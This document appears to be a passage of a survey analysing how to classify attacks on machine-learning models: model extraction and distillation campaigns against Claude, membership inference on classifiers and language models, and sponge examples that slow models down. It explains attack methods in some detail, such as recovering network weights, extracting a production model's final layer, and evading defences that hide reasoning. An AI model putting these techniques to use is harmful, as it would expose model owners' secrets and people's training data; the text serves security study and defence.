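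The last step relies on transfer, the tendency of an input designed to fool one model to fool others too. MetaMind's model had an accuracy of 94.97%, while the surrogate that began with test images reached 81.20% and the one that began with trackpad drawings reached 67.00%. Yet MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images altered to fool the more accurate surrogate and 78.72% of those altered to fool the less accurate one. The alterations were fairly strong, shifting pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, though a person could still read the digits.

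Papernot and colleagues concluded from a similar test on traffic signs that a surrogate's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how well its attacks transfer. But in their comparison of nine surrogate designs for the digits, attacks from the more accurate designs generally transferred better, and the correlation works out to about 0.88. Accuracy therefore seems to help, but an evader can succeed with a copy too inaccurate to sell.

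The surrogate does not have to be the same kind of model as the target. Papernot and colleagues used logistic regression surrogates to attack models hosted by Amazon and Google. The Amazon-hosted model misclassified 96.19% of the altered images, and the Google-hosted model misclassified 88.94%. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regressions can serve as surrogates for every type of model studied except decision trees.

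### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, gave the two goals separate measures. Let T be the target, C the copy and y the correct label for an input x. Then:

- accuracy is the probability that C(x) = y
- fidelity is the probability that C(x) = T(x)

Suppose the target labels 90 of 100 images correctly. A copy that repeats all its answers, including the ten mistakes, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A copy that corrects the mistakes has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%. A thief would prefer the corrected copy, but someone planning an evasion attack needs the faithful one because the attack exploits the target's mistakes.

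Fidelity depends on which inputs the attacker cares about. Its strictest form, functional equivalence, requires C(x) = T(x) for every possible input. Researchers use the terms differently. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes fidelity from functional equivalence, while Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, define fidelity as equivalence on all inputs.

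The two goals also call for different queries. Aiming for accuracy, Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that reads house numbers from photographs with 97.36% accuracy. Their attacker had the 73,257 training photographs without the labels, and asked the target to label only 250 of them. The copy trained partly on its own guesses about the rest and reached 95.82%. Ordinary training on 4,000 labels from the target reached only 94.25%. A thief with plenty of relevant data can therefore steal an accurate model with a few unremarkable queries.

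Training a copy like this is a poor way to achieve high fidelity. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the exact training set and settings of a target that classified clothes. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of images altered to cause mistakes and 60.2% of random images. Also matching the random choices made in training raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%. Small differences in how the hardware did the calculations were enough to make the models diverge.

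They therefore directly recovered the weights of networks with a single hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. If the attacker moves the network's input steadily in one direction, the network's output changes in straight segments that bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. The change of slope at a bend comes from that neuron alone and reveals its weights, apart from their scale and sign. A few more queries determine the sign, and the scale doesn't affect the network's output.

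The method used about 150,000 queries to copy digit recognisers with 12,500 parameters, and the copies matched the originals on all 10,000 test images. Jagielski and colleagues then added a training step to the method and copied networks of up to 400,000 parameters. Every attack they designed on those copies also fooled the original.

Defences affect the two methods differently. The direct method needs very precise numerical outputs, and Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that any of the usual ways of limiting the output defeats it. The thief's queries do not depend on earlier answers, so they get past detectors that look for suspicious sequences of queries.

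### One layer of a production model

Carlini and colleagues extracted a language model's final weight matrix, W, which is not very useful for either theft or preparing another attack. In its last step, the model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by W to produce one score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores cannot vary freely. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every list of scores would lie on the same plane, and from the third query onwards each list would be a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can therefore collect lists of scores until every new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is h. The same calculation yields W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

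OpenAI did not publish these scores, but its interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time until those tokens appeared in the top five with the token that was normally most likely. They then compared the five log-probabilities and repeated the process across the vocabulary.

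They found that OpenAI's models ada and babbage have h = 1,024 and h = 2,048, and recovered their entire final layers for $4 and $12, respectively. They also obtained h for one version of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200. They estimated that recovering its final layer would cost about $2,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed the sizes.

A thief cannot run a single layer of a model as a product. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the layer, though they thought it might help later attacks. But the queries revealed information that OpenAI had kept secret.

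### Distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its language model Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

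Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) named seven companies and gave totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

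*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. US agencies had already accused six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September.

The counts and attributions in the table are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. The rows cover different periods, so they are not a ranking. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a rival model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector owes to distillation.

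When Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Alibaba had not responded to an earlier accusation. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later named among the seven. Tian called distillation a widely used compression technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that in September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. The dispute is partly about classification. Vicens and Baptista (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, describe what Anthropic alleged as "hacking attempts", while Tian's term would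 suit an ordinary engineering method.

If Anthropic's account is right, the companies wanted accuracy and had little interest in fidelity. They concentrated on valuable skills such as coding, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics, which suggests that it did not want a faithful copy of Claude.

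Some of the alleged conduct doesn't fit the usual definition of extraction, which assumes that the copier can query the model. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't need to query the model for that part of its training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies for training. Some of those requests contained private data and working passwords, so the alleged extraction also exposed this information to Anthropic without the customers' knowledge.

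### What countermeasures achieve

The simplest defence is to return less information. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, though it still worked much better than an attack that used only labels.

In the spam filter example, rounding damages the stolen copy more than the evasion plan. Rounded to two decimals, the filter's three answers become 0.01, 0.12 and 0.27, and the attacker calculates weights of 2.60 and 3.60 and a bias of −4.60. The copy is visibly wrong. But if the attacker uses it to disguise the same message, the real filter's spam probability falls from 0.993 to 0.57, and a slightly larger change would get the message through.

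Removing probabilities from the output altogether raised the average number of queries needed to copy a two-class linear model from 41 to about 2,050. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one training record can change what an observer sees, but it does not prevent extraction because it does not hide the model's parameters. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. One defence the researchers suggested was to forbid users to adjust token scores and see log-probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

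Making extraction more expensive deters people who copy a model to save on fees more than people who copy it to evade detection. Copying to save money makes sense only if the copy costs less than the queries it replaces. Tramèr and colleagues observe that someone trying to get past an intrusion detector may be willing to pay a hundred times as much.

Anthropic describes individual distillation incidents but gives no overall success rate for its defences against them. It hides Claude's full reasoning and shows a summary, which is less useful for training. One company responded by testing more than 12,000 ways of extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company built a larger campaign on those that worked. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. Zhipu gave up on extracting cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable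 publicly available model, but switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. These incidents suggest that the defences make distillation slower and more expensive. Measuring their value would require comparing rival models trained with and without the material they block.

### Confidentiality, a step in a chain, or a gain in knowledge

Biggio and Roli classify extraction as an attack on privacy or confidentiality, and Jagielski and colleagues also treat the model's confidentiality as the target, whatever the attacker plans to do next. This classification works best when the owner was keeping something secret, such as a filter's weights, the size of a layer or a model's full reasoning. It can be applied without guessing the attacker's motives, and it covers a competitor who only wants a copy of the model. NIST's label, "privacy", is misleading when the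 only victim is a company.

Model extraction is harder to call a breach of confidentiality when the attacker collects only what the owner sells. MetaMind's service returned a label for every image it received, and Papernot and colleagues needed nothing else. A company that distils ordinary answers may break its contract and take the owner's customers, but the owner chose to send each answer. The best argument for calling this a breach is that the secret is the model's behaviour as a whole, which only many answers together reveal.

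A taxonomy can also classify extraction as a step in a longer attack, which Vassilev and colleagues say it often is. Security analysts call such a sequence a kill chain, and catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS organise attacks along similar lines. The spammer fits this pattern well. The pattern also explains why a rough copy may be enough. Owners keep adjusting their models, which *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) gives as a reason not to aim for a perfect copy.

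But a competitor who uses the copy in its own business isn't preparing another attack. Classifying by later use would also leave the spam filter's three queries without a category until somebody used the results, and the category would change if a thief later sold the copy to a spammer. This kind of preparation also doesn't always involve extraction, because a grey-box attacker can train a surrogate without querying the target.

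The remaining option is to record what the attacker learned. In the spam filter example, the attacker starts out knowing the features X and the algorithm f, in Biggio and Roli's notation, and learns the parameters w from three queries. Jagielski and colleagues describe the same shift when they write that extraction lets a black-box attacker mount white-box attacks on the copy. This option also covers partial results. Carlini and colleagues moved a short way from black-box towards white-box knowledge, without obtaining a usable copy or planning a further attack.

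This approach handles distillation poorly, because a company can train a strong rival on Claude's answers and still know almost nothing about Claude's parameters. Taxonomies also use the knowledge axis to describe what an attacker knows at the outset, but extraction changes what the attacker knows. Extraction therefore needs two entries on that axis, one for before the attack and one for after, much as a backdoor needs two on the stage axis.

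Confidentiality is the best main category because it applies to both the thief and the evader, whatever either does next. The attacker's knowledge before and after the extraction belongs in a separate field, and any later attack should have its own entry linked to the extraction. An investigator who found the three test messages in the filter's logs could then immediately record that the filter's weights were exposed, and add an evasion attack only if they found evidence of one.

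## Does membership inference breach privacy or confidentiality?

Membership inference reveals whether a given record was in a model's training set, whereas model extraction reveals the model itself. The attacker already has the record, so they learn nothing new about its contents. Any harm comes from what membership in that training set implies, so the same finding can harm a patient in one case, a company in another and nobody in a third.

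### A guessing game

According to Vassilev and colleagues, membership inference began with statistics computed on genomic data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on classifiers trained by commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

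1. The challenger draws a training set from a larger population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger secretly flips a coin. Heads means picking a record from the training set, and tails means picking a fresh record from the same population.
3. The challenger hands the record to the attacker, along with its correct label.
4. The attacker queries the model, may draw other records from the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

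Random guessing is right half the time. Because the training records and the other records come from the same population, an attacker can tell them apart only by using the model. Several later experiments mistakenly drew the two from different populations.

### Two ways to guess

The simplest attack, the loss-threshold attack, classifies a record as a member of the training set whenever the model's loss on it is below a fixed cut-off. The loss is a measure of error that training is designed to reduce. For a classifier, the loss on a record is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and 0.50 gives 0.69.

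Its weakness is that a model may classify an easy record, such as a clear photograph of an ordinary ship, with high confidence whether or not it trained on that record.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by estimating how much difference training on this particular record would make:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which are surrogates for the target, on data from the same population. Half of them train on the record and half do not.
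2. The attacker reads off each shadow model's p for the record and converts it to a score, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
4. The attacker computes the target's own score and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A ratio well above 1 points to membership.

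Suppose the target model gives the same p of 0.982, which is a score of 4, to two photographs, one of an ordinary ship and one of a ship photographed from a strange angle. The loss-threshold attack treats them alike. For the ordinary ship, the shadow models' scores average 4.2 with the photograph in training and 4.0 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is about 0.98, so the score is almost no evidence of whether the photograph was in the training data. For the ship at a strange angle, the averages are 4 and 1 with the same standard deviation, so the ratio is e^4.5, or about 90.

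Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their tests, though the same set can be used to test many records. They also describe a version that requires less computation because it trains only models without the record, then checks whether the target model's score would be unusual for a non-member. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes LiRA as widely considered the best attack of its kind when false positives must be extremely rare.

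### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same average accuracy (0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%), but Attack A exposes one user in every thousand with certainty, while Attack B is useless.

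The loss-threshold attack has a similar problem in practice. On a model that classifies small photographs, it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every photograph was a non-member, as the attack predicted.

This becomes visible when the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack calls members) is separated from the false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it calls members). The table gives results on two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Long and colleagues' outlier attack makes confident guesses only about unusual photographs.

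| Attack | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: true positives at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier attack | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Ranked by accuracy, the loss threshold beats the outlier attack easily. Ranked by the members it can name with few mistakes, it comes last.

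A low false-positive rate matters most when members are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 people took part in a study. An attack that finds all 20 but has a false-positive rate of 10% also flags 998 others, so about 2% of the people it flags took part. An attack that finds only six of the 20, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, flags about ten others, so about 38% of the people it flags took part.

### The same answer, different injuries

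Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. If a hospital trains a model only on such patients, an insurer who has a record of someone's age and blood results can use membership inference to learn a diagnosis that the record did not contain. Correctly inferring even one person's diagnosis this way is a breach of privacy.

Now suppose that a manufacturer trains a model on vibration readings from a supplier whose identity it keeps secret. A rival with some of the supplier's readings runs the same attack and learns where the data came from. The breach is one of confidentiality, because no person appears in the data. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a catalogue from IBM, warns of this kind of loss when it says that membership inference could show competitors how a company trained a model and help them replicate it.

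Membership inference on a public web page listing a museum's opening hours may breach neither privacy nor confidentiality. The page's contents are not secret, and if everybody assumes that the developer collected most of the web, confirming that the page was in the training data reveals little. *AI Risk Atlas* rates models with publicly available data as more exposed to the attack, but this rating concerns the likelihood of an attack and leaves open whether anyone would be worse off.

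An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book without permission can also run the attack. Like the attacker in the game, she holds the text, queries the model and guesses whether the text was in the training data. If her suspicion is right, she is the wronged party. It is less clear whether she breaches the developer's confidentiality, because the dispute is partly about whether the developer is entitled to keep its use of her book from her.

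The queries could look the same in all four cases, so to decide what the attack damaged, an investigator has to know what the training set was, whom its records describe and who had a right to secrecy. An attack can damage more than one interest. The hospital, for example, might also have wanted to hide which clinics supplied its data.

### One heading for two interests

Vassilev and colleagues follow the field's habit of grouping membership inference and model extraction under "privacy", but they recognize that the two attacks harm different interests. They divide the heading into attacks on data privacy and attacks on model privacy. In a footnote, they explain that a privacy violation, for extraction, means the loss of confidential information about a model, which may lead to further harm to individuals, such as identity theft.

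The shared heading has some merit because both attacks draw information out of a deployed model through its answers, and a team that monitors queries can look for both without knowing who would be harmed. But dividing attacks into those on data and those on models does not separate harm to people from harm to owners. The rival who discovers the manufacturer's supplier has attacked "data privacy" even though the data is not about any person. The two interests, privacy and confidentiality, also belong to different parties. A company can give up its own confidentiality by publishing a list of its data sources, but it cannot give up its patients' privacy for them.

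The defences give a more practical test of the heading. Differential privacy is the main one against membership inference. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and a training procedure M with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models on which the attacker would answer "member". The left side is then the true-positive rate for that record, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate:

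true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This holds for any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The table leaves out δ, which is usually tiny.

| ε | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | No limit | 14.8% |
| 19.61 | about 328 million | No limit | No limit |

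With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 5, the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit. With the ε that Vassilev and colleagues report for the 2020 US Census release, the formula limits the attacker only when the false-positive rate is below about three in a billion.

An attack may fail even when ε is large, because the guarantee covers the worst case and real attackers may do much less well. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also recommend auditing. In one common method, the auditor plants recognisable fake records, called canaries, in the training data and measures how clearly they show up in the model's output.

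Differential privacy does not protect the model against extraction, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge. They add that several studies found it ineffective against property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

Even against membership inference, differential privacy protects a patient better than a manufacturer. A guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for k records together. If ε = 1, a patient with one record gets the full guarantee, but a manufacturer that wants to hide its use of 20 files from one supplier gets ε = 20, which is no protection in practice.

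A reader who looks up defences against membership inference under "privacy" may pick one that protects people's records but leaves a company's secrets exposed. It would be safer to classify the attack by what it discloses, a fact about the training data, and to record separately whether the disclosure breaches a person's privacy, the data owner's confidentiality, both or neither.

### How well does it work on language models?

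Most studies of language models report the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC averages over all false-positive rates, so it shares some of the faults of accuracy, but it shows when an attack has no signal.

Many early membership inference results were inflated because the members and non-members came from different populations. One widely used test, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so a classifier could do well by learning to tell old articles from new ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, recount that a classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate.

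Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping partway through training. Developers shuffle the data beforehand, so text from just before and just after that point comes from the same population, but the model has seen only the earlier text. Wang and colleagues ran six attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs lay between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance.

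Those attacks did not use shadow models, which take a lot of compute to train at this size. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) did use them. It trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 shadow models each time. When the models saw each text once, with the usual amount of data for their size, the best AUC was 0.699, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Repetition helped the attacker. In a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

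The success of membership inference also depends on the kind of text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and the best reached an average AUC of 0.68. Much of that performance came from curated mathematics problems. The best attack that needed no labelled examples compares the model's loss on a text with how far the text can be compressed. Its AUC averaged 0.59 on data from the first round of training and 0.78 on data from the middle round, which contained the mathematics problems.

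Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to playing the original game on a real training run. They repeated the 50-billion-token middle round of OLMo 2 1B's training from its official starting point, with the data in the official order. Before training, they made 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. For comparison, they used the developer's own model, which was not trained on the inserted documents.

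For new documents inserted once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767. At a 1% false-positive rate, the comparison found 3.8% of members. If one document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of accusations would be wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text raised the average share found to 16.5%, with 52.0% for posts from the question site StackExchange and 5.5% for scientific papers. For papers inserted eight times, the share was 79%, although the group was small. No real attacker has the comparison model, and without any comparison the best AUC was 0.566.

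### Can a test prove that a developer used a book?

An author has to convince a judge that her book's membership inference score would be very unlikely if the developer had not used the book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that she cannot do this for a commercial model. To estimate the false-positive rate, she would need models trained the same way without the book, and she has none. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data, and retraining would cost too much even if they did.

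Using other texts as stand-ins does not solve the problem. Books published after the model's training differ from hers in date and subject, as the Wikipedia articles did. Even unpublished drafts, which seem better, are flawed because publishing a book leads other people to write about it on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" in it.

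Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted into the training data also became more probable under their model, apparently because they had inserted so many similar papers. The increase was 0.0421 per token on their log-likelihood scale, with a further 0.0232 for the papers the model had trained on. An auditor without matched non-members for comparison could mistake the first increase for evidence that a paper was in the training data.

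Their experiment also shows that the argument against proof weakens when more documents are tested. With 13 matched pairs instead of one document, a test had an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. When they replaced the ideal comparison model with another official run that used the same data in a different order, 14 pairs were enough. A publisher with many works might therefore build a good case against a developer who had released its recipe and data, but the objection still holds for closed models.

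Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence. The first is a canary that the author plants before publication. Suppose a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number, chosen from a billion possibilities, in an article. A model that wasn't trained on the article would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking that number among the 1,000 it rates most probable. The second kind is a statistical watermark in the text. Both require the author to plan ahead.

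The third is getting the model to reproduce a long passage. Failing to do so does not prove that the developer left the passage out of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for one of Hayes and colleagues' models, 713 were in the training data, but even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

Courts may not need any of these methods. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions, without considering any technical analysis of the model.

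### What is a member when copies abound?

The membership inference game assumes that a record is either in the training set or not. On the web, a news agency's story may appear on 50 sites with small changes. If the developer collected one version and the auditor tests another, the correct answer is that the tested version was not in the training set.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how often the attack gets this wrong. They compared four conditions, in which the exact record and its near-duplicates were each either in or out of the training data. An ordinary test includes only the two conditions without near-duplicates. For the main experiment, they took 200 news stories with naturally occurring variants and fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

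They set LiRA to a 1% false-positive rate in the usual way. When the training data contained a variant of a story but not the exact story, LiRA wrongly classified the story as a member 99.70% of the time. A simpler loss test, set to a 5% false-positive rate, was wrong on 88.00% of such stories but on only 1.20% of stories with no variants, so the variants caused the errors. On Wikipedia passages, with a smaller model, near-duplicates raised the error rate from 1.40% to 81.00%.

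Removing duplicates did not fix the loss test's errors. Liu and colleagues deleted variants above a similarity of 0.80, on a scale where 1 means identical, and retrained. Among the stories whose remaining variants scored between 0.70 and 0.80, the loss test was still wrong 99% of the time. For paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original, the error rate was 10%.

These models had been fine-tuned on the stories, and without near-duplicates the attack worked almost perfectly. The rates would probably be lower for pretraining, where the attack is already weak. But a small share of variants is enough to make a test unreliable. If LiRA had the same error rates and 10% of the non-members had a variant in the training data, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 10.9% instead of 1%.

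A stricter threshold makes the loss test miss most members. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold until the test's error rate was only 5% even with variants present, the share of members it found fell from 34% to zero for stories without variants, and from 99% to 17% for stories with them. However, the test could reliably detect whether some version of a story was in the training data, with an AUC of 0.98.

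One response is to change the definition of membership. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines it by the runs of n tokens a text shares with the training data. If n is the length of the whole text, only an exact copy counts, while smaller values allow looser matches. Other definitions count texts with a similar meaning as members, but *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that poisoning the training data can make membership tests fail under these definitions too.

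The right definition depends on the harm. For the patient with a rare disease, detecting even a slightly different version of her record is enough to reveal the diagnosis, because that version is still about her. For a newspaper, it may matter a great deal whether the developer copied the story from its site or from a partner that had licensed it, and the test cannot show which happened. The manufacturer's rival has the same difficulty if two suppliers sell nearly identical readings.

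The protection that differential privacy gives a person also depends on what counts as one record. If a hospital sets ε = 1 for each scan and a patient has eight similar scans in the training set, her guarantee is only ε = 8. An attack's true-positive rate for her could then be nearly 3,000 times its false-positive rate.

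## Do inputs that only slow a model down count as availability attacks?

A sponge example is an input crafted to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. Unlike model extraction and membership inference, which take information out of a model, it may reveal nothing and cause no mistake. It counts as an availability attack if it delays or stops other people's use of the system. Most experiments measure only the model's extra work, but whether that work makes anyone wait depends on the system around the model.

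### Why inputs of the same size differ in cost

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sponge Examples*, found two reasons why inputs of equal size can need very different amounts of computation.

One factor is the number of tokens. A language model has single tokens for common words and breaks unfamiliar words into pieces. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which becomes 4 tokens. With one typo, "Athazagoraphpbia", it becomes 7, and "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" becomes 16. All three strings are 16 characters long.

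A translation model then writes its output one token at a time. For each new token, it looks up every input token and every output token written so far, so n input tokens and m output tokens require nm + m(m − 1)/2 look-ups. The table uses the token counts above with invented output lengths. In the last row, the strange input also keeps the translator from stopping.

| Input of 16 characters | Tokens in | Tokens out | Runs of the model | Look-ups |
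|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athazagoraphobia | 4 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| Athazagoraphpbia | 7 | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/ | 16 | 16 | 16 | 376 |
| A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/ | 16 | 200 | 200 | 23,100 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of runs grows 50-fold and the number of look-ups 1,050-fold. The total computation would grow by a factor between those two, because each run also does work that doesn't depend on the length of the text.

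The other reason is that inputs differ in how many zeros they produce inside the network. Many networks replace every negative intermediate value with zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros makes such a chip do more work. Attacks on vision models mostly have to rely on this effect, because these models usually crop or scale every image to a fixed size.

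### Finding costly inputs

Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge examples with a genetic algorithm, which works in four steps:

1. The attacker generates a pool of random sentences or images.
2. The attacker runs each one through the model and records the energy or time it takes. An attacker who knows the parameters can estimate the number of operations instead.
3. The attacker keeps the costliest 10% as parents.
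4. The attacker combines pairs of parents, for example by joining the start of one sentence to the end of another, changes some words or pixels at random, and returns to the second step.

For images, an attacker who has the parameters can also use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's internal values. The attacker repeatedly shifts the pixels to make those values larger. This doesn't work directly on text, because there is nothing halfway between two words.

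Both searches score inputs only on resource use and ignore the model's answer, so a sponge example may or may not also cause an error. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which attacks networks that communicate in spikes, describes the original sponge examples as preserving the predicted class, but the original searches do not require this.

The table compares sponge examples with natural inputs of the same size. The image results come from a simulated chip that skips zeros, and the others come from a graphics processor.

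| Task | Input size | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 30 | 1.28× | 0.82× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| Translating English to German | 15 | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| Classifying images | Fixed | 1.01× to 1.03× | Not reported |

In the first row, the model used more energy without taking longer, although Shumailov and colleagues warn that such short runs are hard to time. The effect on images was too small to measure reliably on a graphics processor. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later found simpler attacks on vision models that work about as well as the originals but need far less computation to prepare.

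The largest slowdown came from a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator. Shumailov and colleagues fixed the input at 50 characters and scored each candidate input by its response time. Response time rose from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a 6,000-fold increase. Some translations were thousands of characters long. Azure reported confidence above 0.9 in them, but no ordinary 50-character text needs a translation that long, so they were probably wrong as well as slow.

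### Errors or waiting?

Barreno and colleagues' 2006 definition of an availability attack required enough errors to make the system unusable. Under that definition, a sponge example that leaves the answer correct does not count, however long the answer takes.

Vassilev and colleagues use the ordinary security meaning of availability and define an availability attack as one that disrupts the ability of "other users or processes" to obtain timely and reliable access. A correct but late answer can meet this definition, but only if the delay affects someone other than the attacker. Shumailov and colleagues sent Azure one sponge example at a time, at night, to limit the disruption. They showed that attackers could slow their own requests 6,000-fold, but not that any other customer had to wait.

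Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless list "energy-latency attacks" under availability. Their glossary defines these attacks by their effects on the machine, such as higher latency, temperature and energy use, and doesn't mention other users. The grammar example, which used 28% more energy but took no longer, nearly fits the glossary's description but doesn't meet their definition of an availability attack.

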